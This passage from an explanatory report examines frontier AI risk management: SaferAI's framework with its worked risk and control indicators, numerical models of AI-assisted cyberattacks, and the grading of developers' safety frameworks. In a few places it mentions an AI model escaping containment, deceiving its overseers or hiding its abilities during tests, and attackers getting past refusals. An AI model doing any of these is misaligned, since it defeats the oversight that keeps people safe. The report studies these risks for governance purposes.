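By then SaferAI had published its own alternative, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Campos and colleagues. The paper is more conciliatory than the post. It keeps the central idea of responsible scaling, that greater capabilities require stronger safeguards, and adds the stated risk tolerance that Campos had found missing. The framework has four components: identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance.

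To identify risks, a developer starts with the known risks in the research literature. It then conducts open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed. SaferAI gives the example of chain-of-thought, the technique of having a model reason in steps before it answers. This technique was hard to foresee, and it made models more capable, and so riskier, in almost every area. Finally, the developer models each risk by writing out the steps that could lead from the AI model to the harm. These measures respond to the charge about comprehensiveness, although open-ended testing cannot prove that a list is complete.

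During risk analysis and evaluation, the developer sets its risk tolerance and translates it into measurable limits on capabilities and safeguards. Like GovAI, Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the tolerance, but they want developers to set one until regulators do. They argue that a company that states no tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies how much risk it accepts.

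Treatment means putting the safeguards in place and checking that they work. The framework has three kinds:

- *Containment* controls who can get hold of the model, for instance through secure storage and programmes to detect disloyal employees. For a model that acts autonomously, it also means keeping the model itself from escaping.
- *Deployment measures* limit what users can do with the model, through filters, training to refuse requests and identity checks.
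- *Assurance processes* are methods for showing that a model which could cause great harm will not do so, such as examining its internal workings for signs of deception.

Under the framework, the developer repeats its tests during training as well as after release, because people could lose control of an AI model while it is still in training. It schedules these tests by growth in computing power and also at regular intervals, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. Testers should try at least as hard as an attacker would to draw out the model's abilities, and outsiders should be able to run tests of their own.

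The governance component resembles the three lines of defence that Schuett had recommended, with external auditors as well as internal ones. Each risk has an owner, a senior manager responsible for it. Campos and colleagues add public disclosure and attention to culture. People at each level of management have a reason to pass on good news and hold back bad news, so executives may see only a small part of what their staff know.

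The developer records all this in a risk register. For each risk, the register lists the owner, the level before and after safeguards, the indicators for capabilities and for safeguards, how the two sets of indicators correspond, and the next steps with deadlines.

Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, because strong security takes a long time to build and starting early reduces the pressure from a release date. Developers would use scaling laws, the observed relationships between computing power and performance, to predict which limits a planned model will cross. Such predictions suit dangers that people have already foreseen. They would not have helped with chain-of-thought, so the framework also requires open-ended testing during training.

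### How a risk tolerance becomes a pair of indicators

A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how large a risk is. The most important ones are test scores, but a developer could also track the number of criminals who use language models. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of attempts to bypass a model's refusals that succeed. The developer sets a threshold for each indicator and pairs the thresholds, so that a model that reaches a certain score must have a safeguard that performs at least at a certain level. If the safeguard cannot, Campos and colleagues say that development must stop until it can, and they include no exception for a developer that believes it is safer than its competitors.

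GovAI's method also starts from a tolerable level of harm and works back to a capability. SaferAI's adds a calculation of how good the safeguards must be once a model has that capability.

Campos and colleagues give one sample pair, which they describe as fictional. If a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, the developer must maintain "security level 3". This is meant to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year. The level comes from a scale that rates how well models are protected against theft. In his 2025 talk, Campos explained it as protection against every thief, including the company's own employees, except a state.

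The paper has no calculation connecting the score and the security level to the 1 percent, so the remaining figures in this example are invented. Security level 3 does nothing about customers who misuse the model, so the developer needs a control indicator for them as well. Suppose that for a model scoring 60 percent:

- With ordinary security, criminals have a 20 percent chance of stealing the model in a given year. At security level 3, the chance is 3 percent.
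- A stolen model leads to a $500 million loss one time in ten.
- Customers make 50 serious attempts a year to attack a company with the model's help. Each attempt that gets past the filters has a one in 1,000 chance of causing such a loss.

Theft at security level 3 uses up 3% × 10% = 0.3 points of the 1 percent, which leaves 0.7 points for misuse. With no filters at all, misuse would add about 50 × 0.1% = 5 points. The filters can therefore let through at most 0.7 ÷ 5 = 14 percent of attempts. The developer rounds this down to 10 percent to leave a margin:

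| Route to a $500 million loss | Ordinary security, no filters | Security level 3, filters stop 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 20% × 10% = 2% | 3% × 10% = 0.3% |
| Misuse by customers | 50 × 0.1% = 5% | 5 × 0.1% = 0.5% |
| Total yearly risk | 7% | 0.8% |

Under the full rule, a developer whose model reaches 60 percent on Cybench must maintain security level 3 and use filters that stop at least 90 percent of serious attempts at misuse. If the best available filters stop only 80 percent, misuse adds 1 percentage point, bringing the total to 1.3 percent, and development stops.

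The calculation also shows how much weakening a safeguard raises the risk. According to Campos, Anthropic removed insider threats from its definition of level 3 security ten days before it released Claude Opus 4. The company said it had changed its view of the risk, while Campos suspected it was not ready to meet the original standard. If dropping the protection against insiders raised the chance of theft in the example from 3 to 7 percent, the risk from theft would rise to 0.7 percent and the total to 1.2 percent, above the limit. A developer that had published its figures would then have to defend a new estimate or improve its filters.

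Campos and colleagues compare the risk tolerance to a budget that the developer divides among dangers. They would let the company's strategic priorities and the benefits of each capability influence the division, so a company that specialises in coding might accept more of its risk from cyberattacks. This is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a tolerance, because the company's commercial plans would help determine which dangers the public bears.

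### The estimates behind the pairs

A pair's reliability depends on the estimates that connect it to harm. If customers in the example make 150 serious attempts a year instead of 50, misuse adds 1.5 percentage points and the total risk is 1.8 percent. The developer's indicators would not show this increase, because the model's score has not changed and both safeguards are on target. The filters would have to stop more than 95 percent of attempts to bring the risk back under 1 percent.

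The indicators can also mislead if they count single requests. Suppose the filters stop 90 percent of harmful requests in a laboratory test. An attacker who rephrases a request ten times, with the same 10 percent chance of success each time, has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, chance of getting through at least once. The indicator has to measure how often persistent attackers eventually succeed, which is much harder to test.

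The score in the pair raises a similar problem. Campos and colleagues want experts to choose test tasks so that a score has a clear real-world meaning. Their sample pair instead uses an existing benchmark, and they do not explain what someone could do with a model that scores 60 percent but not with one that scores 50.

xAI's draft framework of February 2025 shows how a company can adopt scores without this link. It gave 15 percent as an example of a limit on a virology test, beside the 22.1 percent that expert virologists averaged, as METR reports in the March 2025 edition of its comparison. A limit below the experts' score sounds cautious, but it does not tell anyone how likely an attack becomes when a model passes it.

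SaferAI acknowledges much of this. Campos and colleagues write that linking capabilities to risks numerically "remains challenging", and that current methods cannot rigorously show that a set of safeguards keeps risk below the tolerance. SaferAI adds that the framework is not yet "fully adequate", because the thresholds ought to depend on how a developer deploys a model as well as on what the model can do. A model with ten million users poses more risk than the same model with a thousand. SaferAI left deployment out of the thresholds to keep the framework close to developers' existing practice. Its next project used numerical models of AI-assisted cyberattacks to supply some of the missing estimates.

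Campos and colleagues report that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gives strong guarantees for a large language model, so the safeguards for the most dangerous models are incomplete. They suggest measuring assurance by, for instance, the share of a model's components that researchers can reverse-engineer accurately, and they ask developers for a credible plan to create an assurance process. Hubinger had taken much the same position in 2023. He wanted scaling policies to leave an explicit gap for tests that did not yet exist and to block further scaling until researchers filled it.

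Developers' own policies had the same weakness. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), published that November, found that many frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to their potential real-world impact. SaferAI's framework at least requires developers to make that link.

### G42's framework

SaferAI's most direct claim to have influenced a developer concerns G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that signed the Seoul commitments. In his 2025 talk, Campos said that SaferAI "co-wrote" G42's framework. G42 describes the work on its website as a collaboration with SaferAI and METR, but in its press release it says only that the two groups supported the framework's development and that their insights helped shape its governance and safeguards.

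The company confirms that SaferAI took part, so this is better evidence than a group's claim usually is. But the company does not confirm that SaferAI wrote any of the text, and because METR was also involved, it is hard to tell which group contributed what.

G42's framework sets capability thresholds for two dangers. The biological threshold covers a model that enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon, or that helps design novel weapons with much greater potential for damage. The cyber threshold covers a model that automates powerful attacks that could cause critical damage. The press release also mentions thresholds for autonomous decision-making, but G42's website lists autonomy only as a possible future addition.

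G42 applies stricter safeguards as a model becomes more dangerous, with four levels for deployment and four for security. At deployment level 2, for example, it monitors use in real time and filters prompts, and at security level 3 it encrypts the model and requires several people to approve access. A governance board oversees compliance, and the company promises internal audits, yearly external reviews and a transparency report. In March 2025, METR found that G42's framework had all nine of the elements it looks for, including conditions for halting both development and deployment. Of the other eleven policies, only those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had all nine. METR had helped shape G42's framework, but the elements are simple enough for anyone to verify.

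G42's framework is thorough by the standards of responsible scaling, but it includes little of what SaferAI wanted to add. Its two thresholds do not specify a likelihood, an amount of damage or a test score. The phrase "introductory" experience of biology raises the same question that Campos asked about life sciences degrees in 2023. On its website, G42 describes the safeguard levels as lists of measures, such as filtering and encryption, but sets no performance standard for them, so the levels do not work as key control indicators.

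G42 may have wanted something it could carry out quickly, since it planned to introduce the framework in three phases over more than a year. SaferAI was finishing its own framework at about the same time. Six months later, Campos said no company was systematically stating in advance, for all its risks, the score at which it would stop.

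## SaferAI's numerical models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI's framework gave a sample pair of indicators without a calculation to support it. In December 2025, SaferAI published three papers that try to provide one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for tracing the steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each path is. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a six-step procedure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack. In its Code of Practice, the EU had already asked developers to model their risks, so that request is not evidence of the papers' influence.

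### From an attack scenario to a yearly loss

Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and attack to create scenarios, then cut the list to nine with the help of four cybersecurity experts. The scenarios range from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a leading state's hackers stealing missile designs. Two involve ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, and two involve sabotage of power companies. The team preferred attacks that were realistic and historically common. It kept only those in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so any finding that AI raises the risk in most scenarios is partly a result of the selection.

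The team then split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. Multiplying these factors gives the expected yearly loss. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided the attack into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and assumed that the attacker must complete every stage.

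The baseline is the loss when AI gives attackers no real help. Murray and colleagues based it on case studies and figures from police forces, government agencies and security companies, and an expert reviewed each scenario. The data are poor because attackers do not publish their failures and victims often do not disclose attacks.

To include AI in their models, the researchers needed measures of its abilities, so they examined more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers linked each factor to one of the two benchmarks, though some of the links are loose. For example, they tied ransom payments to Cybench because some of its tasks involve encryption, but noted that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

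Finally, a Bayesian network, a type of model that Berkeley's researchers later proposed for phishing, combines the estimates. Its input is the hardest benchmark task that the AI can solve, which determines how likely each possible value of each factor is. A computer draws one value for every factor, multiplies the values to get a yearly loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each time, all the values come from a single expert, so one expert's high estimate of the number of attackers stays with that expert's high estimate of the damage.

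### Nine experts and five simulated ones

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on one scenario, ransomware against small firms. A typical question was how likely a given attacker would be to complete a given stage with an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. Each expert had to answer 50 such questions, one for each combination of ten factors and five levels of difficulty. Each answer consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts followed a variant of the Delphi technique, with two rounds of estimates and an online discussion in between.

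Some answers were odd. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, and another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty. The experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and these disagreements grew as the tasks became harder. Some thought AI would bring new criminals into ransomware. Others replied that the main barrier was getting accepted by an established criminal group, and that AI does not change this.

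For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It gave the model five professional roles, such as malware analyst and threat intelligence analyst, and asked it for estimates in each. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

SaferAI also ran the simulated experts on the small-firm scenario to compare them with the human ones. Their estimates of the chances of completing each stage differed from the humans' by 6 percent on average and by at most 15 percent. The language model's estimates of quantities were often lower than the humans', by up to 70 percent. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, and the humans' estimates implied a much larger rise in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The language model also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, which is inconsistent because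 the question assumed that the AI could also solve all the easier tasks.

The results for eight of the nine scenarios depend on a language model standing in for humans, and its totals were very different from theirs in the only direct comparison. Nobody has records that would show which were closer to the truth. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that language models would make risk estimates cheap, fast and repeatable if their forecasting ability extends to structured questions of this kind. SaferAI's comparison supports that condition for probabilities but not for quantities.

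### Ransomware against small firms, worked through

Murray and colleagues estimate that about ten criminal groups carry out this kind of attack. They start from an assumed 700 partners of ransomware services and narrow these down by size, target and method, with a 90 percent range from 1 to 40 groups. Each group makes about 200 attempts a year (75 to 500). Most stages succeed more often than they fail, but the groups have to complete all of them, so only 6.4 percent of attempts succeed. A success costs the victim about $0.8 million, made up of $650,000 for recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, counting the firms that refuse to pay:

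10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The simulated experts then estimated the same factors for attackers with AI. The table uses their most likely values, multiplied in the same way:

| | No AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
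| Loss per success | $0.8m | $0.92m | $0.95m |
| Expected yearly loss | $102m | about $260m | about $600m |

None of the factors doubles in the middle column, but the yearly loss rises two and a half times. That increase is only a rough guide, because Murray and colleagues warn that combining most likely values is statistically unsound. Their own results come from the repeated sampling. With the AI of late 2025, the 90 percent range for the yearly loss is $9 million to $1.7 billion, a difference of about 200 times. With AI that solves every task, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion.

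The most common sampled loss for late 2025 was $103 million, almost the same as the baseline. This does not mean AI made no difference, because the distribution has a long tail of very large losses that puts its average well above its most common value, and the baseline figure did not come from sampling.

Murray and colleagues checked the baseline against real ransom payments. The ten groups would collect about $20 million a year. Scaling that up to all the attackers the researchers assume are active gives an estimated worldwide total of about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put the 2024 total at $813 million. The match is encouraging, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the estimated loss, and the check does not test the effect of AI.

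### Results across the nine scenarios

Expected loss with late-2025 AI was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest percentage increase was for amateur phishing, where the language model's rationale included AI's usefulness for researching victims and personalising emails. The estimates were considerably higher still for AI that solves every benchmark task.

The expected loss fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools could mislead attackers or get in their way. The expected loss could also fall even if AI had no effect on the attackers, because the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Such ranges leave out some of the rare, very large losses, which lowers the average. The same flaw may hide part of the rise in other scenarios.

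No single factor explained the rise across all the scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Because the factors multiply, the researchers measure each one's share of the rise by the logarithm of its proportional change. By that measure, the higher chance of success accounts for more than half of the rise between the first two columns of the table above.

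SaferAI had paired small and large targets to see whether AI would let attackers take on better-defended victims. It found no clear sign of this for ransomware but some sign for sabotage, where the number of attackers rose more for large power companies than for small ones.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and think the models are more useful for setting priorities. All the estimates assume that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities and that defenders do not adapt. The researchers defend the first assumption by arguing that determined attackers can currently get round most safeguards, and the second by arguing that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

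SaferAI suggests that a later version of the models could include the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards as a multiplying factor. In the worked example, AI adds about $158 million a year. If safeguards stopped nine in ten attackers from using the AI, and the rest benefited as much as before, the addition would fall to about $16 million. Until SaferAI adds this factor, a developer can use the models to help set a key risk indicator, but not to determine how well the matching safeguard must work.

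### Benchmarks that run out

Once an AI model solves the hardest task in a benchmark, SaferAI's method gives the same estimate for every more capable model. Models were already solving a growing share of Cybench's tasks when the papers appeared. GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of them in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent of the tasks Anthropic ran in 2025.

Scores are hard to interpret even before that point. The best AI agent that Murray and colleagues knew of had solved five BountyBench tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. The researchers describe the procedure as imperfect.

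SaferAI later presented the work on the forum LessWrong as *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. A critic commenting there doubted that benchmark scores were much of a guide to the likely impact of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026. SaferAI's researchers agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation, and said they were working to add more realistic tests, analysis of model transcripts and records of actual incidents.

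### Detailed questions or one big question

The same critic argued that SaferAI should ask experts directly how much damage a model will cause. Attackers make more attempts when attacks pay well, and defenders spend more when losses mount, but SaferAI's method treats the factors as independent. An expert who estimates the total can account for these effects. SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and may each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. They cited older research in which detailed questions produced better estimates, but acknowledged that it might not apply here.

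The critic still argued that if experts agree on the details but disagree about the total, they disagree with the model that connects the two, and that the method hides this disagreement. SaferAI's researchers conceded that they had not tested the alternative. They would like to use both methods and correct one against the other, but they lack the time and the money to pay enough experts.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 general forecasters using broad questions, including one about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put that risk at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models reached certain capabilities. A regulator can compare these estimates with a limit, but they don't show which step a safeguard should block. The critic has the better argument if the aim is to predict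 total harm, but SaferAI does if the aim is to decide where to intervene.

The experts may all be wrong in the same direction on either kind of question. Murray and colleagues recruited people who were available, not a representative sample, and they acknowledge that everyone's estimates could be far from the truth. The five simulated experts are even less independent, since they are all the same language model. SaferAI responds that publishing numbers lets other people find and correct particular errors. It cites the first systematic probabilistic study of reactor safety, which the NRC published in 1975 and partly rejected in 1979. The study had nevertheless found that seemingly minor events contributed most to the risk, and the Three Mile Island accident followed that pattern.

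### Loss of control

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues said they had designed the procedure to cover loss of control as well as misuse. The factors suit misuse much better. Researchers can count ransomware groups and study their past attacks, but they have no comparable record of AI models escaping human control. A hacking benchmark also measures what a model can do when asked, which is little help in estimating how often it would do the same thing unprompted. In the LessWrong discussion, SaferAI's researchers said they were now taking a very different, more qualitative approach to loss of control.

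Touzet and colleagues offer another way to deal with risks that nobody can estimate well. They compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that each combines probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. Aviation, for example, requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. AI developers do not understand their models well enough to offer such guarantees, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into provably safe AI systems.

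### Wisakanto and colleagues' broader method

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, published a different adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment in 2025. Murray and colleagues describe it in the methodology paper. Assessors start with the AI system itself and go through its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what its setting allows it to do, looking for hazards. They then trace how each hazard could lead to harm and estimate the likelihood from three terms:

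P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

With invented values of 50, 20 and 1 percent, the result is 0.1 percent, or one in 1,000. The assessors place this figure in a broad band of odds rather than relying on its exact value. They then combine the band with a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, in a ten-level risk matrix.

SaferAI's range for the yearly loss in the ransomware example spans a factor of about 200. If each band covers a factor of ten, a band or two would convey the total almost as well as a dollar figure, without suggesting false precision. But a rise of two and a half times could easily stay within one band, so assessors could miss the risk that a new model adds.

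Murray and colleagues object that searching for hazards can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. But the search may also reveal unprecedented dangers. SaferAI's nine scenarios are mostly variations on attacks that have already happened, and its researchers accept that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different method.

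## Grading the developers' safety frameworks

Some researchers began to judge the policies that developers had already published, while others worked on estimating risk. By September 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic had safety frameworks, and the remaining Seoul signatories were due to follow. Each company decided for itself whether its framework was adequate. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) of GovAI argued that developers should not "grade their own homework".

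The researchers hoped that public grades would expose weaknesses in the frameworks and give companies a reason to compete on safety. They also wanted regulators to start practising grading the frameworks, since a future law might require officials to judge them. Most people lack the expertise to tell a sound framework from one that only makes the company look responsible.

### GovAI's rubric

The rubric has seven criteria in three categories:

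| Category | Criterion | Question for the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does it allow for mistakes and surprises? |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? |
| Adherence | Compliance | Is the company likely to keep them? |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Do the responsible staff have enough resources and independence? |
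| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do outsiders review the framework and audit its use? |

Each criterion gets one of six grades from A to F. An A means any further improvement would be marginal, and an F means almost every part needs work. Alaga and colleagues list 21 indicators to make the criteria more concrete. One indicator of robustness is whether the company adds safeguards before a model reaches the threshold that requires them.

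Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. Independent experts could grade the frameworks in a survey, ideally of more than 20 people, or as a Delphi panel. Auditors could also grade them, with access to confidential documents and staff. That access would help them judge, for example, whether the safety team can resist pressure from the product team. Ultimately, Alaga and colleagues want governments to decide whether a framework is adequate.

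They graded only five invented frameworks, as an illustration. They acknowledge that graders would often disagree, especially about the middle grades, and that the rubric does not specify which commitments a company should make. They also advise against a single overall grade, because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and As for everything else might be clear, well staffed and regularly audited but still fail to keep people safe.

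### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI published its first ratings a few weeks later. *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) covered them in TIME on 2 October. SaferAI rated Anthropic highest of six companies, with a "moderate" 2.2 out of 5. It rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak", and gave xAI zero. Campos said the ratings would fill a gap until governments made their own assessments.

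In a second round in July 2025, Anthropic scored 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. Semafor reported that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as much as Meta in the first round. This may be partly because SaferAI had changed its method. In 2024 it considered everything a company had published, including research papers, but it now considers only the safety framework. Meta did not have one until February 2025.

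The fullest account came in December. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve developers that METR lists as having published a framework. They used 65 criteria, which they derived from SaferAI's own framework of February 2025. The criteria fall into four dimensions, which match that framework's components and are each worth a quarter of the total. The table gives the scores in percent:

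| Developer | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 21 | 18 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
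| Nvidia | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 18 | 10 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| Median | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Best existing practice combined | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 | 54 |

The bottom row shows what a company would score if it matched the best developer on every criterion. The gap between that row and the median is widest for governance. Only Anthropic describes an executive risk officer in any detail. Seven of the twelve frameworks do not mention internal audit of AI risk, which GovAI's experts had endorsed in 2023. Banks and nuclear operators have long had such roles, which developers could copy. In risk analysis, even the bottom row reaches only 39 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet.

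### From a quotation to a score

For each developer and criterion, the researchers quote the relevant passages, explain their score and suggest improvements. The possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 percent. A framework gets 0 if it does not mention the subject, 10 if it barely mentions it, and 25, 50 or 75 if it covers it partly, moderately or well. A company gets less credit for writing that it "may" do something than for promising to do it.

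One criterion is whether the developer has defined its risk tolerance for every risk, at least in words. Meta scored 75 percent because it lists, for each kind of risk, the "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent", such as widespread economic damage from automated scams. xAI gave figures for misuse, "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages", but scored 50 percent because it set no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10 percent for referring to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

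Meta's score is generous, because its list of outcomes to prevent shows which harms the company cares about but not what probability of each it will accept. Two companion criteria require probabilities, and no developer scored above 10 percent on either.

The three criteria together make up 80 percent of the score for setting a tolerance. That score is 35 percent of risk analysis, which is a quarter of the total:

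0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.07

Only 7 percent of the overall score depends on whether a developer has defined a risk tolerance, although the lack of one was central to Campos's objection in 2023. SaferAI also averages the scores for its four dimensions, so a framework with full marks in three and zero for risk analysis would still score 75 percent. Alaga and colleagues had suggested multiplying the scores for their three categories, so that a very low score in one would pull down the total. If SaferAI multiplied its four scores, the framework with zero for risk analysis would score zero overall.

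### What the percentages measure

Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies promise in their safety frameworks, so Anthropic's score of 34 percent does not measure how safe its models are. A company may do more or less than its framework promises. For example, xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without the report that usually contains them.

The researchers also checked whether a commitment exists without judging its quality. A clear capability threshold can still be set so high that a dangerous model falls below it. The researchers accept that developers might reasonably keep their policies flexible while learning how to manage risk. But vague policies are of little use to outsiders who want to hold a company to its commitments.

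Grades depend heavily on the standard used. In 2023, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared company policies with the 42 practices in the UK government's guide and found that no company met more than 82 percent of them. SaferAI calls its criteria aspirational and bases them on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It did not score any companies from those industries, so its results don't show how close a well-run airline or reactor operator would come to 100 percent.

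Small differences in rank mean little. Coverage of the risks in the research literature is worth 5 percent of the total, so a change from 50 to 75 percent on that criterion adds 1.25 points. That is more than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, or between Meta and Google DeepMind. Two SaferAI researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it, not the independent panel that GovAI recommended. The published quotations partly make up for this, because readers can check the reasoning.

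### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks a panel of reviewers to grade companies on 33 indicators in six domains, including safety frameworks, current harms and governance. Its *AI Safety Index 2024*, published in December 2024, gave Anthropic's framework a D+, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's a D−, and Meta and xAI, which had not published one, an F. The *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* raised Anthropic and OpenAI to a C and the other three to a D+.

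Fortune (2025) reported that in the December 2025 round, the top three companies received overall grades of C+ or C and the other five received a D or D−. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), companies still lacked independent oversight, measurable thresholds and clear triggers for safeguards. SaferAI found much the same, but the two findings are not fully independent, because one of the institute's evidence sheets uses SaferAI's terms for risk and control indicators and the same two headings as SaferAI's section on risk tolerance.

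The two groups also disagree about what some frameworks contain. The Future of Life Institute found no control indicators in Meta's framework, but SaferAI gave Meta 75 percent for its security standards, one of which limits access to the most dangerous models to a small number of experts. xAI's August 2025 policy limits its model to answering fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions. The institute counted this as a quantitative threshold, though one that xAI had not connected to any threat or safeguard. SaferAI gave xAI zero for numerical standards on misuse safeguards and wrote that no developer had a measurable standard. A score of 10 percent would have fitted SaferAI's scale better, since xAI clearly addresses the subject.

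### The review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In April 2025, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks, without grading them, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. All three were researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, but the views in the paper are their own. They compare developing frontier AI to walking through a minefield. A developer has to avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and avoid the ones it cannot yet detect. They found that most companies tried to do the first and largely ignored the last.

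Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that no threat it had left out of its tests posed substantial risk. But it had left out the danger from highly persuasive models because it did not understand that danger well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that a lack of understanding, unlike a low estimate of the risk, does not justify leaving a threat out. They also object that companies treat a model's test results as the limit of its abilities. Test results show only the least a model can do, since users may later get more out of it and the model may hide some of its abilities.

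All three assessors found that developers do not clearly state how much risk they accept. Collman and colleagues also agree with SaferAI that the frameworks barely address unknown dangers. SaferAI gave nine of the twelve developers zero for this and the other three no more than 10 percent.

Stelling and colleagues attribute some of the gaps in the frameworks to the youth of the field and think developers could improve substantially by copying each other. Collman and colleagues instead suspect that companies avoid publishing risk estimates because honest ones would show that they should stop. They offer no evidence from inside the companies, but the incentive they describe is real. If they are right, a developer could earn a much better score from SaferAI and still be running an unacceptable risk.

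### How developers responded

Few companies have responded publicly. Semafor reported that, after SaferAI's second round, Google DeepMind said the ratings did not take all of its safety work into account. This is true but does not explain why the company left that work out of its framework. When the Future of Life Institute published its December 2025 grades, Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety as its models advanced. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), xAI sent what appeared to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies", and the other six companies did not immediately respond.

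Little evidence suggests that the grades led companies to improve their frameworks. Meta and xAI did better in the institute's index after publishing frameworks in February 2025, but they had promised at Seoul, before any grades existed, to publish them. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks in August and September 2025, soon after SaferAI's second round. The changes that Stelling and colleagues list, such as xAI replacing "would" with "may", all lowered the companies' scores on particular criteria.

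The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index again put Anthropic first overall, while OpenAI led on risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause. Anthropic came first even though it had removed its promise to pause unilaterally that February.

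### Advising companies and rating them

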